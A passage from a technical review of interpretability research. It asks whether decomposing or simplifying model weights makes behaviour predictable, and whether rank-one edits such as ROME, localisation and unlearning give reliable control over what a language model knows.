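In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) had a similar problem with one matrix in Gemma-2-2B. As in the earlier interpretability test, a language model looked for the odd one out among five texts. It scored 0.20, the same as guessing, for the adversarial method's subcomponents and 0.62 for the parts from their own method. The adversarial method's subcomponents also overlapped heavily in the tokens that activated them. Training them to match the matrix's output helped, but they still did worse than the other method's parts. Both studies come from researchers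 with competing methods, and neither group repeated the original experiment of decomposing a whole model. Still, the two groups agree that the final output is a poor training signal for a single matrix deep inside a larger network.

Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone can't determine the right decomposition, because weights don't show which computations the model uses on real text. Their method finds sparse features in the activations and pairs each one with a rank-one part that is on only when the feature is active. They applied it to a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. But they no longer require the parts to add up to the original weights or to withstand removal in any combination, because the training losses that enforce these requirements had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The parts are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to think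 they correspond to separate mechanisms in the original network.

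## From readable parameters to predictable and controllable behaviour

Even if a decomposition produced parts that anyone could read, it would not settle the last claim of the hopeful argument, that people can predict and change what they can read. Prediction and control need separate tests because a good account of the weights may help with one but not the other.

### Four combinations

Readable parameters and predictable behaviour can occur together, separately or not at all.

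| | Behaviour predictable | Behaviour hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters readable | A circuit for nested lists | A chaotic network of rank 3 |
| Parameters not readable | Bracket classifiers with a telltale attention pattern | Bracket classifiers with a hidden shortcut |

Gao and colleagues used the nested-list circuit to predict errors on long lists, which is the kind of prediction we hope readable parameters will allow. In the chaotic network, however, we could write down the equations for all three variables and still fail to forecast their values, because a tiny error in the starting state keeps growing.

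Both bracket examples come from one experiment. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(", so the researchers reserved strings like it for testing. Every model scored at least 99% on strings like those in the training data. On the reserved strings, different groups of models followed different rules.

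The researchers could often tell which rule a model would follow from its attention on familiar strings. If a head treated positions with closing brackets ahead differently from other positions, the model usually went on to apply the nesting rule. However, this attention pattern was often not what made the model follow the rule. When the researchers forced attention to be uniform, models with one common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely, so those heads had been making the models follow it less closely.

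Some one-layer models trained without weight decay used the hidden shortcut, judging the new strings by their first bracket alone. That shortcut would mislabel half of the invalid strings in the familiar data, so the models can't have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from a circuit left over from early training, but they haven't traced that circuit in the weights.

The attention result is encouraging for prediction, but it depended on comparing hundreds of models trained on the same task, which a developer with only one large model cannot do.

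### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

People usually interpret a network by studying a simplified version, such as one that keeps only its largest singular directions, and assume that the original works the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running the simplified versions as standalone models.

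They trained two-layer transformers on sentences made of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The task was to supply the right closing bracket, at least ten positions after its partner. To do this, the second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The researchers collected that layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training sentences, applied the SVD, and projected them onto the first k singular directions. If P is the projection, the attention score becomes

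xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀPW_K)xⱼ,

so the simplified head has a query-key matrix of rank k or less.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. The two often disagreed on new structures, which the original handled almost perfectly. The original also had more trouble with brackets nested more deeply than in training, getting about 75% right. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original still did well. Anyone who relied on these simplified versions would have underestimated the original model. Grouping the queries and keys into clusters had a similar effect.

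A third simplification, which made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified version matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This simplification uses no training data, so choosing directions from the weights instead of from activations wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

The SVD probably fails here because it keeps whatever varies most, and the details that matter on new inputs may vary little. In the bracket models, the largest directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. If a model represents that feature at strength 10 and the exact depth at strength 1, the first accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the squared size. A one-dimensional summary would then seem accurate but fail on inputs that require the exact depth. *Learned feature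 representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this in a small network. Two principal components were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java, simplified one attention head at a time, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's wherever the original was right. The two agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Cutting one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. But there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps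 because real code offers other clues to the right bracket. The problem is therefore worst where a model depends on one precise mechanism, and a mechanistic explanation would be most useful in those cases.

### Do tested mechanisms predict better?

Sharkey and colleagues argue that accurately predicting a model's behaviour in new situations is difficult, and arguably impossible, without understanding its internals. For example, the bracket classifiers' behaviour on familiar inputs was compatible with at least two rules, so observing more of it couldn't have settled which rule a model had learned. Researchers should be able to predict behaviour in new situations more accurately from a mechanism they have tested by intervening on it.

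*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. They included the task in which John gives Mary a drink, which models solve by tracking the position of the right name. They located a subspace of the activations that carries this position. For each new prompt, they copied the subspace's value into other prompts that the model was known to answer correctly. If the outputs changed as that value implied, they predicted that the model had answered the new prompt correctly.

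They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the names came from another language, the copying method scored 0.997 and the model's own confidence scored 0.767. The copying method did best in eight of ten such tests across five tasks. Its advantage was much smaller on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where researchers know little about the mechanism beyond how the model picks an option. With distracting text added, it scored 0.81 and confidence scored 0.77. On ordinary MMLU questions, confidence did slightly better.

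The method has to run the model on the new prompt, so it checks an answer instead of predicting one from the weights. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects on the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

A mechanism's role can also change when the data change. In the bracket classifiers, a quarter of the heads of the common type attended to the opposite kind of position on the new strings. Making all attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Much of the evidence for circuits and subcomponents comes from ablations on familiar text, which may therefore reveal little about what those parts do on other text. The case for mechanisms is strong when researchers know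 the whole mechanism and have tested it on shifted data, but few explanations of language models meet both conditions.

### A rank-one edit

Control looks easier, because changing a fact may require only one small update. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. An input k identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the output Wk encodes what the model has stored about it.

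To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, we need a different output v for the same input:

(W + ΔW)k = v, or ΔWk = v − Wk.

The right-hand side is the correction. Many matrices ΔW would supply it. The condition fixes the dot product of each row of ΔW with k, and the shortest row with a given dot product points along k. The smallest possible update is therefore

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ/‖k‖².

This is a rank-one adapter that detects k and adds the correction. It also affects every other input x that isn't perpendicular to k:

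ΔWx = (v − Wk)(k·x)/‖k‖².

If x and k have the same norm, the fraction in this formula is the cosine of the angle between them. An input whose cosine with k is 0.3 then receives 30% of the correction, even if it represents a different landmark. The low-rank update can therefore affect other subjects, although it changes the output in only one direction.

ROME reduces this spillover by accounting for which inputs are common. It replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C is a table of average products between input coordinates, estimated from Wikipedia text, and rescales the update so that k still gets the full correction. Another input x then receives the fraction kᵀC⁻¹x/kᵀC⁻¹k of the correction. Suppose k = (1, 1), the first coordinate's average square is 9, the second's is 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The simple formula gives half of the correction to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), while ROME gives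 a tenth to (1, 0) and nine tenths to (0, 1). This reduces the average disturbance on ordinary text but exposes unusual inputs to more of the correction.

The remaining steps choose k and v. Meng and colleagues set k to the average MLP activation at the last token of the subject's name, over 50 random contexts. They found v by optimising the layer's output until the model predicted the new answer, with a penalty for changing its predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. They then tested the method on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts, making one edit at a time.

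| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The first two columns count how often the new answer is more probable than the old one. The last column counts how often the old answer remains more probable for subjects that should keep it, such as other landmarks in Seattle. ROME was the only method here that did well on all three. But an edit could raise the new answer's probability for those subjects too and still pass the last test, as long as the old answer remained more probable. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing which landmark the model associates with Seattle takes a second edit.

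Because the update is rank-one, it also leaves a recognisable pattern in the edited matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how an auditor can use it to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that was changed.

### Where facts are stored and where edits work

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer, then restored one internal activation at a time and measured how much of that probability returned. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, helped most. Edits there also generalised best, which they took as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

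That argument relied on averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* repeated the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. If the best layer to edit were the one that stores the fact, edits to a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

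Tracing may have predicted editing success poorly in part because there were few failures to predict with ROME, whose average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But tracing was also a poor predictor for paraphrases and related subjects, for other editing methods, and for attempts to erase or strengthen a fact. It was most informative in an artificial task that used the same noisy inputs as tracing itself, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results.

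The researchers suggest that an edit can override what other layers add to the residual stream. So tracing may correctly locate the information without helping to decide where to intervene.

### Handles that control without explaining

An intervention can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for activation patching, which copies part of a model's activation from one prompt into another. If the output changes to suit the first prompt, researchers often conclude that the copied part carries the relevant feature.

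Suppose an MLP has two hidden numbers, and later layers receive only the second. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), so the MLP's output is 0 for both and tells the rest of the model nothing about which prompt it has. Now copy only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from A into B:

| Activation for prompt B | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (−1, 0) | 0 |
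| Diagonal component copied from A | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole activation copied from A | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal component differs between the prompts because of the first number, which has no effect on the output. Copying this component from one prompt to the other also changes the second number, which affects the output but doesn't normally vary. The patch therefore controls the output, even though the model never used this direction to distinguish the prompts.

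Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the same John and Mary task. Patching along it in one MLP removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they left out the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream had similar effects in all three corresponding tests, so these tests can distinguish a real mechanism from a dormant pathway.

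They also showed that ROME's edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction of the MLP's activations. A rank-one edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why an edit's success in a layer is unrelated to whether the fact is stored there.

Earlier work on truthfulness found 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a seven-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, while steering random heads did little. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) suspected that this difference came from the steering method. They instead trained rank-one updates to favour true answers, restricting them to chosen heads. With these better edits, 16 random heads often worked as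 well as the selected ones. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five each matched the effect of fine-tuning across all the layers, though none of the five had stood out in the original search.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a compact way to change a model, because the edit can be made in many places. For the same reason, a successful edit is weaker support for any explanation based on it. The adapter directions that induce misalignment and the hand edit to emoticons need support from other tests before we can treat them as evidence of how a model works.

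### Removing knowledge

How much the location of an edit matters may depend on what the edit has to achieve. A developer who wants to replace an answer only needs the new one to outweigh the old, but one who wants to remove dangerous or private knowledge has to ensure that nobody can recover it.

Simple removal tests also suggest that location is unimportant. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which updating randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well as updating the regions picked by localisation methods. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a possible counterargument, that tracing can pick the wrong stage of the computation. The paper's hypothesis is that an edit will be more robust where the model looks a fact up than where it later extracts the answer, because information left in the residual stream could still reach the output by another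 route.

A difficulty with all these comparisons is that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training facts into known weights. They continued training models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. They used masks, as in gradient routing, so that each group's data updated only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

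Precision here is the probability that a method's changes single out a randomly chosen weight that holds the unwanted details over one that doesn't. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, while a method that was told which weights to change scored 0.915. Yet by the usual output tests, the existing method removed the addresses almost as well.

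The difference was clearer when the researchers tried to extract the deleted addresses. They fine-tuned each model on other people's details, then prompted it repeatedly for the addresses. Two methods that first choose which layers or modules to edit leaked a large share of them. The best existing method leaked fewer, and the method that used the known locations leaked the fewest. But these last two were equally resistant for phone and licence numbers.

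This is some evidence that correct localisation makes removal more durable, but the test was unusual. Ordinary training probably doesn't scatter a person's details over random individual weights, and methods that choose whole modules could hardly find such a pattern. The method with the known locations also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with. Running that objective on an equally large set of wrong weights would show how much of the benefit came from location. Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training. For existing models, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one input when choosing which weights to update.

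### Thousands of edits

The small effects that edits have on unrelated inputs can accumulate. Suppose an unrelated input has a cosine of 0.05 with the key of every edit, and all the keys and corrections are of equal length. Each edit then adds 5% of its correction to that input's output. After 1,000 edits, the total change is about 1.6 times the size of one correction if the corrections point in unrelated directions, and 50 times if they all point the same way. In the second case the change grows linearly with the number of edits, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same linear growth as a worst case. It also reports that the main directions of the model's representations drift as edits accumulate, so the actual damage can be greater than this calculation suggests.

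Later edits disturb earlier ones too. If the keys of two edits have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the second edit adds 30% of its correction to the first fact's output. In tests on two models with seven and eight billion parameters, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that earlier editing methods had deteriorated badly by 4,000 edits.

One remedy is to protect chosen inputs exactly. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, removes from k every direction that the protected inputs use. If P is the projection that does this, the simple update becomes (v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ/‖Pk‖². The edited subject still gets the full correction, and a protected input gets none because it is perpendicular to Pk. In practice, developers have to estimate the protected directions from a sample of text. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the protection is therefore only approximate, and that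 unintended changes to the protected outputs accumulate over a series of edits.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect part of the weights instead. They found that a model's general abilities depend closely on the largest singular directions of its original matrices, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt those directions. Protecting them helped preserve both the edits and the model's general abilities in runs of up to 20,000 edits. Here the SVD is useful for control even though it doesn't show what the protected directions mean.

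Some of the damage comes from making the edits one at a time. Two keys with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are still linearly independent, so a single update can give both subjects exactly the right output. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that editing in one batch remained effective after 10,000 edits, while the best sequential methods degraded. It proposes a sequential method that gives the same result as a batch edit after every step. This would remove the damage from editing in sequence, but not the spillover onto other inputs that batch edits also cause.

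Training on richer data is an alternative to compact updates. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught models new facts through stories and questions that required several steps of reasoning. Over five successive batches, performance on earlier edits fell only modestly, and MMLU scores didn't drop. This series is much shorter than 10,000 separate edits, but the study tests whether a model can reason with a new fact, which ROME's paraphrase test doesn't.

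### What would count as evidence

Each kind of claim needs its own measurement and a comparison that could prove it wrong.

| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Certain weights hold the information | What the model loses without them, and how quickly fine-tuning restores it | The best possible edits to equally many random weights |
| The parameters are readable | How well a written account predicts the effect of changing them, on new text and with other parts switched on or off | Accounts of random directions or untrained weights |
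| Behaviour is predictable | The accuracy of forecasts for a new kind of input | Forecasts from past outputs and confidence alone |
| Behaviour is controllable | Success on paraphrases, and changes to unrelated answers, earlier edits and general ability | Ordinary fine-tuning for the same purpose |

The side effects in the last row follow a list in *KLOD* (2026), which covers generalisation, locality, retention and capability. Checking that knowledge has been removed also requires a relearning test, because the output tests in LACUNA barely distinguished the best existing method from the method given the known locations.

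Researchers testing prediction should record their forecasts before they run the model on the new inputs, because almost any explanation can be made to fit an error that has already happened. They would also need to compare models that differ in rank but perform equally well on familiar data before crediting low rank with an improvement on any of these measures. The prediction and editing studies had other aims, so this comparison is still missing.
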